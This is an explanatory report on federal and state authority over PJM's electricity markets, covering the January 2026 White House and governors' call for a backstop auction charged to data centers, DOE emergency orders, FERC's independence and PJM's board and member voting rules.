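# Federal authority over PJM's electricity markets and the White House auction proposal of January 2026

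## What did the White House and the governors ask PJM to do, and why?

PJM Interconnection (PJM) is a non-profit company that runs the largest electricity grid in the United States. It operates the high-voltage network and the wholesale power markets for about 67 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. In January 2026 two members of President Trump's cabinet and the governors of all 13 states urged PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants and to charge the cost to data centers. Data centers' demand for electricity was growing faster than developers were adding supply. The requests were set out in the non-binding Statement of Principles Regarding PJM (the Statement of Principles). None of its signers could change PJM's market rules.

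PJM proposes those rules itself, but they need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a five-member federal agency that regulates wholesale electricity rates and interstate transmission. The US Department of Energy (DOE), a separate cabinet department, makes energy policy and has some emergency powers over power plants but does not approve PJM's rates. States regulate what households and businesses pay their local utilities.

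### How the capacity auction works

A power plant in PJM earns money by selling electricity and can also be paid for being available. PJM buys that availability, called capacity, in an annual auction (the Base Residual Auction). Each auction covers one delivery year, the twelve months from 1 June. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead, though recent ones have run on a compressed schedule of about 18 months.

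Plant owners each offer a quantity at a price, and PJM arranges the offers from lowest to highest price to form a supply curve. PJM, rather than buyers, sets the demand curve under FERC-approved rules, using estimates of how much capacity the region needs and what a new plant would have to earn. In an order on the auction's price limits, FERC (2025) defined those required earnings as the first-year revenue a new plant would need from the capacity market after counting its earnings from energy and related services. The price is set where the two curves meet, and PJM pays it to every plant whose offer it accepts. An old nuclear plant that offered its capacity for nothing gets as much per megawatt as a new gas plant that offered at $300. Load-serving entities, the companies that buy wholesale power to supply end customers, pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to those customers.

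Capacity prices are in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. PJM rates each type of plant by how much of its output is likely to be available when the grid is at greatest risk, and plants are paid only for that amount. At $333 per megawatt-day, a plant with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of rated capacity collects about $122 million a year before selling any electricity.

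PJM tries to buy enough capacity to meet a reliability standard under which supply should fall short of demand no more than once in ten years. For the 2027/2028 delivery year, PJM calculated that this required a reserve margin of 20%, meaning 20% more installed capacity than forecast peak demand. Its plants had an average rating of 77.2%, so each megawatt of peak demand called for 1.20 × 0.772, or 0.926 MW, of rated capacity. The forecast peak was 164,579 MW, according to Langbein (2025), in *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results*, a presentation to PJM's members. Multiplying the two gives a requirement of 152,400 MW.

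### The shortfall of December 2025

PJM did not get there. On 17 December 2025 PJM (2025) announced that it had bought 134,479 MW in the auction for 2027/2028, at $333.44 per megawatt-day, the highest price FERC's rules then allowed. Utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction brought another 11,299 MW. The total was 6,623 MW below the requirement, and the reserve margin came to 14.8% against the target of 20%. PJM had never before missed the requirement for its whole region. (Some later PJM documents give 6,517 MW and 14.4%. The lower shortfall gives credit for about 106 MW of customers who cut their use when prices rise, and the lower margin covers the auction alone, without the utilities that supply themselves.)

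The miss came on top of a steep rise in cost. The figures below are from PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.8% |

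Customers do not pay all of these totals through the auction, since some load-serving entities own plants or have private contracts. The totals had risen sevenfold, but new plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 774 MW in December 2025.

A higher price would have closed only a small part of the gap in that auction. A temporary cap and floor on auction prices (the price collar) had held the price down. PJM estimated that the price would have been $529.80 without the collar, according to Calpine Energy Solutions (2025), or $523, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026). But only about 810 MW of offers were above the cap, roughly an eighth of the shortfall, and PJM had accepted nearly everything on offer. The cap may still have had an indirect effect, because a developer who expects a low cap has less reason to plan a plant, a risk that PJM acknowledged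 in its auction report.

The forecast peak was about 5,250 MW higher than the one PJM had used in the previous auction, and PJM attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centers. Each megawatt of peak demand requires 0.926 MW of rated capacity, so data centers added about 4,700 MW to the requirement, or about 70% of the shortfall. An increase in the reserve target, which had been 19.1%, accounts for most of the rest.

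Federal officials emphasized supply. In *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), the Department of Energy fact sheet that accompanied the Statement of Principles, they blamed PJM for having "forced" nearly 17 gigawatts (GW) of dependable generation offline during the Biden years. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) counts even more retirements, about 54 GW between 2011 and 2023, but attributes them to environmental regulation and economics, as cheap new gas plants replaced old coal units. Neither PJM nor Charles River Associates describes PJM ordering anyone to close a plant. The retirements explain why the region had no cushion left, but not why PJM went from 139 MW above its requirement in the previous auction to 6,623 MW below it in the next one. The jump in forecast demand is a much better explanation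 for that change.

Missing the target also does not mean that blackouts are expected. PJM said that some plants might postpone retirement and that its demand forecast would probably come down, which it did a month later. At FERC's meeting the day after the announcement, Chairman Laura Swett still called the result "very concerning" and Commissioner David Rosner called it "unacceptable", according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Rosner wanted PJM to file meaningful rule changes without further delay. In July 2026, PJM (2026) reported that the next auction, for 2028/2029, had again ended with a price at the cap, now $325, and a shortfall of 6,831 MW.

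### The January event

The Statement of Principles dates from 15 January 2026. PJM (2026) cited it with that date in a filing to FERC, and the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* also dates the signing to that day. The announcement came on Friday 16 January, at a White House event. Sources give both dates, partly because the event doubled as a signing ceremony and partly because DOE posted a fact sheet on the 16th that begins its account with "Today, January 15".

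The federal signatories were Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who lead the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that coordinates energy policy. All 13 governors, both Republicans and Democrats, signed. Three of them attended the event: Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, Wes Moore of Maryland and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, whose term ended the next day.

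The law firm Akin's *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (2026) reports that Swett also attended. Swett did not sign, but any rule PJM wrote in response would have to go before the commission Swett chairs. PJM was absent because nobody had invited it, and it reportedly took no part in drafting the proposal. Burgum said PJM had received a briefing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump unveils plan to shift power costs to AI data centers* (2026). At the same event, Shapiro threatened that Pennsylvania would "go at it alone" if PJM did not change.

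The governors supported the proposal, but some had reservations. JB Pritzker of Illinois and Philip Murphy of New Jersey sent PJM's board a separate letter the same day, welcoming the price cap and the charges on data centers but raising concerns (Governors of Illinois and New Jersey, 2026). They wanted no sabotage of clean energy, more influence for the states inside PJM, and respect for the independence of energy regulators. Moore also asked for solar, wind and nuclear power alongside the fossil-fuel plants the administration favored.

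### The requests

The White House and the governors mainly asked PJM to hold a Reliability Backstop Auction, beginning no later than September 2026, that would offer new plants a guaranteed price for 15 years. The ordinary capacity auction fixes a price for only one year. A developer borrowing money for a plant that will run for decades has to guess prices in all the other years, and the table above shows how wrong a guess can be. In August 2026, the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) likewise concluded that one-year price signals are not enough to attract the investment the region needs.

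PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved document that sets its rates and market rules, already included a backstop auction. But PJM may use it only after three consecutive auctions with a serious shortfall, and the December 2025 auction was the first. A September 2026 auction therefore needed new rules, which the signatories wanted quickly. CSIS's *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention* quotes them telling PJM that "no further CIFP processes are necessary". The Critical Issue Fast Path (CIFP) is PJM's accelerated procedure for consulting its members, and PJM had just spent months using it to address data centers.

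It is less clear which plants would qualify. Akin describes the 15-year commitments as meant for baseload generation, which runs around the clock, while another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026), refers only to new capacity resources. The trade group Advanced Energy United noted that the often-repeated figure of more than $15 billion of new power plants comes from DOE's publicity. DOE published no calculation with it, so the figure does not show which plants would qualify.

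The signatories proposed that PJM charge the cost of the new capacity first to load-serving entities with new data centers, unless those data centers had bought new capacity of their own or agreed to cut their consumption when electricity is in short supply. Any remaining cost would go to load-serving entities according to their "remaining net short position", roughly the capacity they need but have not secured. Because PJM bills load-serving entities and not their customers, the governors promised to use all their available authority to have state regulators pass the cost on to the data centers responsible.

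Officials' public claims went further than these terms. DOE wrote in its fact sheet that data centers would pay "whether they show up and use the power or not". The law firm Pillsbury, in Gravel2Gavel's *Trump Administration and Mid-Atlantic Region Governors Announce Emergency Reliability Action*, also attributes that obligation to the Statement of Principles, but the more detailed summaries by Akin and Latham contain no such clause. This matters to anyone lending against a 15-year contract, because a data center that never opens cannot pay through its electricity bill. In the Department of Energy's press release, *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), Burgum promised new power "without charging its citizens a cent", but officials also described a weaker aim, making data centers "pay more for new generation than residential customers". The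 Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) says a coalition of technology companies had already committed to funding the plants, though no technology company signed the Statement of Principles.

In a letter that May, PJM (2026) quoted the governors' promise back to them, or to their successors in Virginia and New Jersey, and warned that without new state rules, other consumers could bear the cost.

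For existing customers, the signatories wanted PJM to extend its price collar through the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. The collar, a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, began as a settlement between PJM and Shapiro, who had filed a complaint over the auction's design in December 2024. According to the Pennsylvania governor's office's *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*, Shapiro made the extension a condition of joining and put the savings at about $27 billion over two years. This request progressed fastest, and FERC accepted the extension in April 2026 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026). The extension conflicts somewhat with the auction for new plants, because it holds down the price that ordinarily attracts investment, which the signatories wanted PJM to make up for with special contracts.

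They also wanted PJM's demand forecast, which determines how much PJM buys, to exclude data centers that may never be built. A developer can approach several utilities about one project, and each may report it as future demand. Under the proposal, the forecast would count a large new user only if it had made a verifiable commitment, such as signing a service agreement or posting collateral. US utilities together expected 90 GW of new demand by 2030, while other analysts expected closer to 65 GW, according to an analysis by the consultancy Grid Strategies that the National Governors Association cites.

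The signatories asked for faster interconnection studies, the engineering reviews a plant must pass before it can connect to the grid. They wanted PJM to speed up its review of the current batch of projects, known as Transition Cycle 2, and complete future studies within 150 days, as FERC had envisaged in a 2023 rule. Projects that entered service in 2025 had waited more than eight years on average, according to the Rocky Mountain Institute, a research group. But faster studies would not remove every obstacle. By the December auction, projects totaling about 57 GW had already finished PJM's process and were free to build, but many had stalled over local opposition, permits, equipment or finance.

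In the remaining request, headed "Return PJM to market fundamentals", the signatories asked PJM to begin reforming the capacity market at once, so that new rules would be in place for the auction then due in May 2027. The special auction and the price collar were thus meant to be temporary, with an ordinary market to follow. The signatories left the design of that market to PJM and its members.

### Whose approval the plan needed

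Wright spoke of "our directives", and some press reports described an order. There was none. President Trump issued no executive order, and in DOE's own account the agreement "urges" PJM to act. To turn the requests into something that a power plant owner could sign or a customer could find on a bill, several bodies had to act in turn:

1. PJM's board had to decide what to propose. It published its own plan within hours of the White House event, including a backstop purchase of new capacity.
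2. PJM had to consult its members, among them power producers, utilities and large customers. The signatories had called for no further round of the fast-path procedure, but the board judged the existing backstop rules too thin to use without discussion.
3. FERC had to approve the resulting changes to PJM's tariff. If PJM had declined to propose any, Akin noted, others could have filed a complaint or FERC could have opened a case of its own.
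4. State utility commissions had to decide how load-serving entities divide their share of the cost among data centers, households and other customers.

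## Could the White House or the Energy Department order the auction directly?

Neither the president nor the energy secretary can set wholesale electricity rates or make PJM sign 15-year contracts with power plants. The Federal Power Act of 1935 put wholesale rates under the agency that is now FERC and left decisions about building power plants to the states. The executive branch does have some related powers, including issuing emergency orders to power plants and choosing FERC's members.

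The National Energy Dominance Council, whose leaders signed the Statement of Principles, has no authority over wholesale rates. President Trump created it by executive order in February 2025. An executive order can direct agencies in using powers they already have, but it cannot give a White House council a power that Congress gave to FERC. The council can only call for changes, as Burgum, its chair, did at the January event when he spoke of "demanding immediate reform" (Behr, 2026, *White House, states plunge into power market politics*).

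Trump had also declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025. DOE cites the declaration in its orders to PJM as evidence of need, but relies on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act for legal authority.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Before using section 202(c), the energy secretary must determine that an emergency exists. Outside wartime, the law lists a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, of generating or transmission facilities, or of fuel or water for power plants, and "other causes". The secretary may then order temporary connections between facilities, and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity the secretary judges will best meet the emergency. (The text still assigns this power to "the Commission", FERC's predecessor. Congress moved it to the secretary when it created DOE in 1977.)

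An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the federal agency responsible for the environmental rules at stake. Congress set no limit on the number of renewals.

The companies involved can agree on payment among themselves. If they don't, FERC, not the secretary, sets terms that it finds just and reasonable. In practice, a plant's owner goes to FERC to recover its costs, and customers pay those costs through their utilities.

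The longest-running case in PJM is the Eddystone Generating Station in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation Energy, planned to retire Units 3 and 4, each a 380 MW steam unit that burns gas or oil, on 31 May 2025. On 30 May, Wright ordered PJM and Constellation to keep them available. PJM publicly supported the order, which Wright has renewed roughly every 90 days since. The seventh order, issued on 20 November 2026, runs to 18 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (2026).

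In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-40* (2026), Wright justified the August 2026 renewal partly by recent strain on the grid and partly by forecasts. One DOE model, which assumed about 25 GW of extra demand and 17 GW of retirements, projected that PJM would run short for some 430 hours in an average year. According to the same order, the two units generated 27,239 megawatt-hours between August 2025 and March 2026, about what they could produce in 36 hours at full capacity.

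A reserve plant can be useful even if it rarely runs, because it is needed in the few hours when little other supply is left. The head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, told Congress that grid operators credited plants under such orders with "material contributions" during a severe storm in January 2026. Still, a day and a half of full output in eight months is hard to reconcile with DOE's claim that an emergency has lasted since May 2025.

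In August 2025 FERC approved PJM's method for dividing the cost of keeping Eddystone open, as Reinhart, McGovern and colleagues report. DOE has also kept open J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant outside PJM's region, where losses had reached $180 million by March 2026, according to Rives (2026). By November the owner said it had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*.

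DOE's orders for the summer heat covered much shorter periods, and PJM asked for them. On 17 May 2026, with temperatures in the nineties Fahrenheit in parts of its region, PJM projected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak. It applied for permission to call on customers' backup generators. Wright agreed in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which lasted until 20 May. The order let PJM direct data centers and other large sites to run their own generators as a last resort before or while cutting off customers. Wright exempted hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar sites.

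PJM applied again before a heat wave at the start of July. On 2 July demand reached 162.7 GW, above PJM's summer peak forecast of 156.4 GW. PJM nearly had to use the generators that evening, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), in which Wright extended the permission to 7 July. In orders on 14 July and 1 September, Wright also told PJM to run specified power plants as needed. DOE has issued 43 emergency orders and extensions nationwide since May 2025, more than in any comparable period of the past two decades, according to POWER's *Energy Emergency*.

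### Why DOE has not bought new plants this way

Wright's August order specifies that the Eddystone units are not a capacity resource, so their 760 MW does not reduce the capacity market's shortfall, which was about nine times that size in the December 2025 auction. The orders for backup generators contain the same exclusion.

Section 202(c) is harder to use for new plants. It lets the energy secretary demand electricity from existing equipment, but it has no provision for holding an auction or guaranteeing a developer's revenue. A large gas plant also takes years to build, which is too long to relieve a shortage that needs immediate action.

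The 90-day limit is also a problem, because covering the 15 years in the Statement of Principles would take 61 consecutive orders. A later secretary could let any of them lapse, and opponents could challenge each one in court. An order that raised no conflict with environmental law could run longer, but it would still need an emergency to justify it. The developer would not know its income in advance, because FERC may have to settle the payment terms. Lenders would therefore get almost none of the certainty that the proposed auction was meant to provide.

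### The court ruling of September 2026

On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed DOE's emergency power in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a case about DOE's first order for the Campbell plant. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacement power, and Michigan's utility commission and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the order. According to Inside Climate News, DOE argued that it alone decides whether an emergency exists.

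The court disagreed. Under Judge Pillard's reading, DOE may use section 202(c) only if a power shortage threatens substantial harm and the response cannot wait or be left to the states. Pillard based this partly on the order of the subsections. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan together through voluntary regional organizations such as PJM, and section 202(b) allows FERC to order connections and sales of power when a state or utility asks. The court took section 202(c), which follows them, to be a last resort.

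The court vacated the order and warned that DOE's reading of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

Despite the ruling, DOE issued a seventh order for Campbell on 13 November, as Walton reported, and renewed the Eddystone order a week later. A coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to revisit the ruling, arguing that the judges wrongly limited DOE "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

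Eddystone's own case is unresolved. In May, consumer and environmental groups told the same court that DOE was using its emergency power for long-term planning that belongs to the states (Briseño, *DOE Accused Of Stretching Emergency Power For Pa. Plant*, 2026). In June, challenges to other plant orders were on hold until the court decided the Campbell case (Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*, 2026). Six days after the ruling, opponents asked DOE to reconsider its August order for Eddystone. DOE did not decide in time, which the law treats as a denial, and its docket for the order records the denial on 22 October.

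DOE has a somewhat better argument for Eddystone than for Campbell, because PJM backed the first Eddystone order, whereas MISO had approved Campbell's closure. But Wright relied heavily on forecasts for later years, and the court said that kind of planning belongs to the states. The orders for backup generators look much easier to defend, since PJM requested them to deal with shortages days or hours away. An order to build new plants would be harder to defend than any of these, because the court said states decide which power plants "must be built, expanded, reduced, or shut down".

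### Putting a proposal before FERC

The energy secretary can also propose rules on any matter within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline for final action, under Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, the 1977 law that created DOE and FERC. FERC must consider the proposal, but it alone decides whether to adopt, change or reject it.

Rick Perry, energy secretary in Trump's first term, used section 403 in 2017 to propose requiring grid operators with capacity markets, including PJM, to cover the full costs of power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which in practice meant coal and nuclear plants. FERC voted 5–0 to reject the proposal in January 2018, although Trump had appointed four of the five commissioners. The commissioners found that Perry had not shown that the existing market rules were unjust and unreasonable, which FERC must establish before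 it can replace them. FERC would have to apply the same test if Wright proposed an auction for PJM under section 403.

On 23 October 2025, Wright used section 403 to address a related problem, how very large new electricity users such as data centers connect to the grid. He proposed that FERC take charge of connecting users above 20 MW to interstate transmission lines, which states and utilities had mostly handled. These users would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed, and those that agreed to cut their consumption when asked could connect faster. Wright wanted final action by 30 April 2026, but he could not hold FERC to that date, and it issued its orders in June. His proposal also covered only the connection of data centers and other large users, not the purchase of power plants to serve them.

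### How far the president can steer FERC

FERC is formally part of the Energy Department, but Congress barred the rest of the department from supervising or directing FERC's commissioners. The president has more influence than the energy secretary, mostly through appointments. The president nominates the five commissioners, who need Senate confirmation and serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. The president also picks the chairman from among them, without a Senate vote. The chairman runs the staff and largely controls when a case comes up for decision, but casts only one of the five votes.

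Trump added to this influence in February 2025 with an executive order on independent agencies. It requires them to send significant regulations to the White House budget office for review before publication, and it makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on their staff. The review covers rules of general application, so it would not ordinarily apply to a FERC decision on a single company's tariff, such as PJM's. The provision on legal opinions has no such limit, so a president could use it to press FERC to adopt a particular view of where its authority ends and the states' begins.

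Until 2026 a president could remove a FERC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House nonetheless asked Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner, to resign in April 2025, and he did. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that supported such protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a companion case the Court preserved the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

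FERC was not a party, but few lawyers expect its commissioners to keep their protection from removal without cause. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) treats them as removable at will, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed FERC among the affected agencies. However, the law firm Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey's to the Curb at End of Term* describes the exact consequences for FERC as an open question. The ruling had no visible effect on FERC's membership at first. In August, DOE sent copies of its Eddystone order to the same five commissioners as in May, including the Democrats David Rosner and Judy Chang.

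There are now serious reasons to doubt FERC's independence. The president can fire its members over votes he dislikes, and the threat alone may change votes in ways outsiders would struggle to detect. Swett, who attended the White House event in January, owes the chairmanship to Trump. The unanimous vote against Perry's plan is now weaker evidence of independence, because those commissioners had a legal protection that today's members appear to have lost.

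The case for FERC's independence is that the law limits how it makes decisions. It can accept a rule that PJM proposes, or replace an existing rule after finding it unlawful on the evidence. Either way, it must explain its decision in writing, and the losing side can appeal to a court that the president does not control. Dismissing commissioners would also be a poor way to speed up an auction, because FERC needs at least three members to act and the Senate must confirm each replacement.

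FERC is therefore still independent of DOE, but much less so of the president. A commission eager to please the White House could prioritize PJM's case and interpret the evidence in the president's favor, but it still could not order the auction just because he wanted one.

### DOE's statement of October 2026

By October 2026 DOE was arguing its position in FERC's own proceedings. On 29 September FERC had issued an order on PJM's plan for a backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity. DOE filed a notice of intervention, which makes the energy secretary a party to a FERC case, and a statement supporting FERC's call for PJM to revise its rules on who pays.

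In the accompanying press release, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), DOE urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure needed to serve them. It also urged PJM to use accurate, transparent information about demand and to let large users build, bring or buy their own capacity. DOE linked these requests to the Statement of Principles and to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a related White House initiative from March 2026.

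The release is dated 9 October, ten days after FERC's order, so it cannot have influenced that decision. It may add to the pressure on PJM, since DOE asked PJM to comply "promptly", but DOE set no deadline of its own and threatened no penalty.

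## Who inside PJM decides what is sent to FERC?

PJM's board of managers decides what PJM proposes to FERC about the capacity market, and PJM's members cannot block those proposals. On several other subjects, including the market for day-to-day electricity, the board needs the members' approval before it can file a proposal with FERC in the ordinary way. The backstop procurement was a capacity market matter, so the board made the final decision on it within PJM.

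PJM has more than 1,100 members, including utilities, power plant owners, traders, factories and state consumer advocates. They vote on rule changes and elect the board through the Members Committee.

### The board and its election

The board has nine voting managers, who serve staggered three-year terms, and PJM's chief executive, who has no vote. Managers cannot have a relationship with, or a financial stake in, a company in PJM's markets, according to a fact sheet by PJM (2024). The Operating Agreement, the contract among PJM and its members, requires the board to prevent any member or group of members from having undue influence over how PJM runs the region.

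Yet the members choose the managers. An eight-person Nominating Committee picks the candidates, usually with help from a consulting firm. PJM sorts its voting members into five sectors by type of business, and each sector sends one representative to the committee. The other three seats go to board members, one of whom chairs the committee without voting, so the sectors have five of the seven votes. The Members Committee then elects managers by secret ballot. A candidate needs half of the sectors' combined vote, while most rule changes require two-thirds.

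In May 2026, midway through the consultation on the backstop, the members reelected one manager and elected two new ones (PJM, 2026). One new manager, Charles Berardesco, had been general counsel of Constellation Energy before moving to the organization that writes the grid's reliability standards. No manager depends on any single company for a seat, but one who lost the confidence of most sectors would struggle to win another term. The board therefore has some reason to listen to the members even when their votes are not binding.

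### Filing rights

A utility that wants to change its rates or rules normally files the change under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. FERC must accept the change if it is just and reasonable. PJM counts as a utility for this purpose. Anyone without the right to file under section 205 has to bring a complaint under section 206 and first show that the existing rule is unlawful, which is considerably harder.

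PJM's rules are spread across several documents, and who has the right to file with FERC depends on which document contains the rule. The table below is based on PJM's comments to FERC (2026), except for the last row, which comes from FERC's *Order Rejecting Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement Amendments and Denying Complaint* (2024).

| Subject | Where the rules are | Who can make a section 205 filing |
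|---|---|---|
| Capacity market | Tariff and Reliability Assurance Agreement | PJM, on the board's authority |
| Connecting new power plants | Tariff | PJM, on the board's authority |
| Terms of transmission service | Tariff | PJM, on the board's authority |
| Energy and reserve markets | Operating Agreement | PJM, if the members approve |
| Emergency procedures | Operating Agreement | PJM, if the members approve |
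| Planning of new transmission lines | Operating Agreement | PJM, if the members approve |
| Transmission owners' rates and cost recovery | Tariff | Transmission owners |

(The Reliability Assurance Agreement is the contract that obliges load-serving entities to pay for enough capacity.)

The existing backstop auction is in the tariff, so the board could file the change requested by the White House and the governors even if PJM's members opposed it.

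If the members refuse to change the Operating Agreement, the board can still file a section 206 complaint, but PJM's most direct attempt to do this over its members' objections failed. In 2024 PJM wanted to move its rules for planning transmission lines from the Operating Agreement to the tariff, where it could change them without a members' vote. The Members Committee rejected the idea, giving it 1.227 out of 5. The board told PJM to file a complaint anyway, and FERC denied it in December 2024, finding that PJM had not shown that keeping the rules in the Operating Agreement was unjust and unreasonable. The board would have faced the same difficulty if the backstop rules had been in the Operating Agreement.

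According to FERC's public guide to PJM, two-thirds of the Members Committee can also send FERC a tariff change without the board's approval. This seems to conflict with FERC's 2024 order, which describes PJM's right to file changes to the tariff's terms and conditions as exclusive. Even if the guide is right, the members could have proposed a rival backstop but could not have blocked the board's.

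The states have no filing rights. Each state's utility commission belongs to the Organization of PJM States (OPSI), which advises PJM and meets with PJM's board three times a year, but the commissions do not vote. State consumer advocates vote as part of the sector for electricity customers. PJM says the states chose not to become members when PJM became independent, because their commissioners might later have to rule on matters they had voted on.

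States share some filing rights in MISO, PJM's neighbor to the west, and in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains. The Penn State economist Seth Blumsack writes in *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network* that PJM is the only multi-state grid operator in which states have no formal authority. A governor who wants to change PJM's market rules must therefore persuade the board or file a complaint, as Shapiro did over capacity prices.

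### Where the division came from

PJM was for decades a power pool, in which utilities shared electricity, before it became an independent grid operator. In 1997 most of its utilities proposed the present structure. PECO, the Philadelphia utility, backed a rival plan that would have added public-interest representatives to PJM's governance and eventually turned PJM into a for-profit company. FERC conditionally accepted the majority's plan that November in *Pennsylvania-New Jersey-Maryland Interconnection* (1997).

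Under that plan, an independent board would oversee PJM, while the members kept the right to elect the board, amend or end the Operating Agreement, and give advice. The utilities had put the rules for planning transmission into the Operating Agreement, so the members gained control over changes to them. PJM's present capacity market came later, and PJM put most of that market's rules in the tariff. PJM now calls much of this division of rules between the two documents "an accident of history".

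The transmission owners' rights have a separate origin. These companies gave PJM control of their lines but kept ownership, and they objected when FERC tried to limit their right to propose their own rates. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Atlantic City Electric Co. v. FERC* that FERC could not make utilities surrender their filing rights, though utilities could give some up by contract.

PJM and the transmission owners divided the filing rights in a settlement that FERC accepted in 2003. The owners kept the right to file changes to transmission rate design and the recovery of their costs, along with any other rights they had not transferred. PJM received the exclusive right to file changes to the tariff's terms and conditions. Both must consult the Members Committee before filing these changes, but neither needs its approval.

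Seven companies own most of the transmission network in PJM. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control* (Peskoe 2023) argues that transmission owners can use the separate powers they kept to get around PJM and shield their investments from competition, even though FERC requires grid operators to be independent of market participants. But the owners' filing rights concern transmission, and gave them no control over whether PJM could buy new power plants.

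### How the members vote

The Members Committee votes by sector. PJM calculates the share of votes in favor within each of the five sectors, ignoring abstentions, which gives each sector a score from 0 to 1. It then adds the scores. Most proposals need a total of 3.335 out of 5, just over two-thirds.

The Transmission Owners sector has only 12 voting members, while the Generation Owners have 110. The Electric Distributors, mostly municipal utilities and cooperatives, have 45, and the End-Use Customers, made up of large industrial users and the consumer advocates, have 37. The remaining 321 voting members are Other Suppliers, including traders and companies that pay customers to cut their consumption. Without the weighting, the Other Suppliers could outvote all the other sectors combined.

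Suppose the members voted on a new charge for power plant owners, with these invented results:

| Sector | For | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Distributors | 27 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Generation Owners | 9 | 21 | 0.30 |
| Other Suppliers | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| End-Use Customers | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transmission Owners | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **75** | **35** | **3.30** |

The proposal fails by 0.035, although 75 of the 110 voters, or 68%, supported it. Because a vote counts for more in a sector where fewer members vote, the proposal would pass if one transmission owner switched to supporting it, which would raise that sector's score from 0.30 to 0.40. If one generation owner switched instead, the total would rise only to 3.333, still just short.

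Two sectors that vote unanimously against a proposal can always block it, because the other three can contribute at most 3.00. Even if the other three all score 1.00, the two can block it without being unanimous, as long as their scores total less than 0.335. One sector cannot block a proposal alone, since the other four can reach 4.00.

The sectors often vote in opposing pairs. The studies Blumsack reviews found that generation and transmission owners tend to vote together on the most contentious questions, as do electric distributors and end-use customers. In votes on the capacity market, generation and transmission owners blocked changes that might have lowered costs, while distributors and customers blocked changes that might have raised them. Blumsack concludes that neither side consistently wins in the Members Committee, which has instead developed a "culture of 'no'", though some researchers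 believe the system favors the established companies that designed it.

A corporate group has one vote in the Members Committee, but each of its affiliates can vote in most of the lower committees that prepare proposals, where a simple majority is enough. In October 2025, generation owners had 112 voting members and another 239 affiliates (Greening, Connolly and Lacek, 2025, *PJM Stakeholder Process Training*). A proposal with strong support from power producers can therefore pass the lower committees and still be defeated by their customers in the final vote.

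### PJM's record

According to PJM, from 2023 through the first half of 2026 its members passed 66 of the 75 issues that came to a vote in the two senior committees, or 88%. But many of these were narrow or uncontroversial, and PJM acknowledges that the failures were concentrated among the most important issues. The failed issues included the capacity market's overall design in 2023, the method for rating power plants' reliability in August 2025 and the rules for data centers that November.

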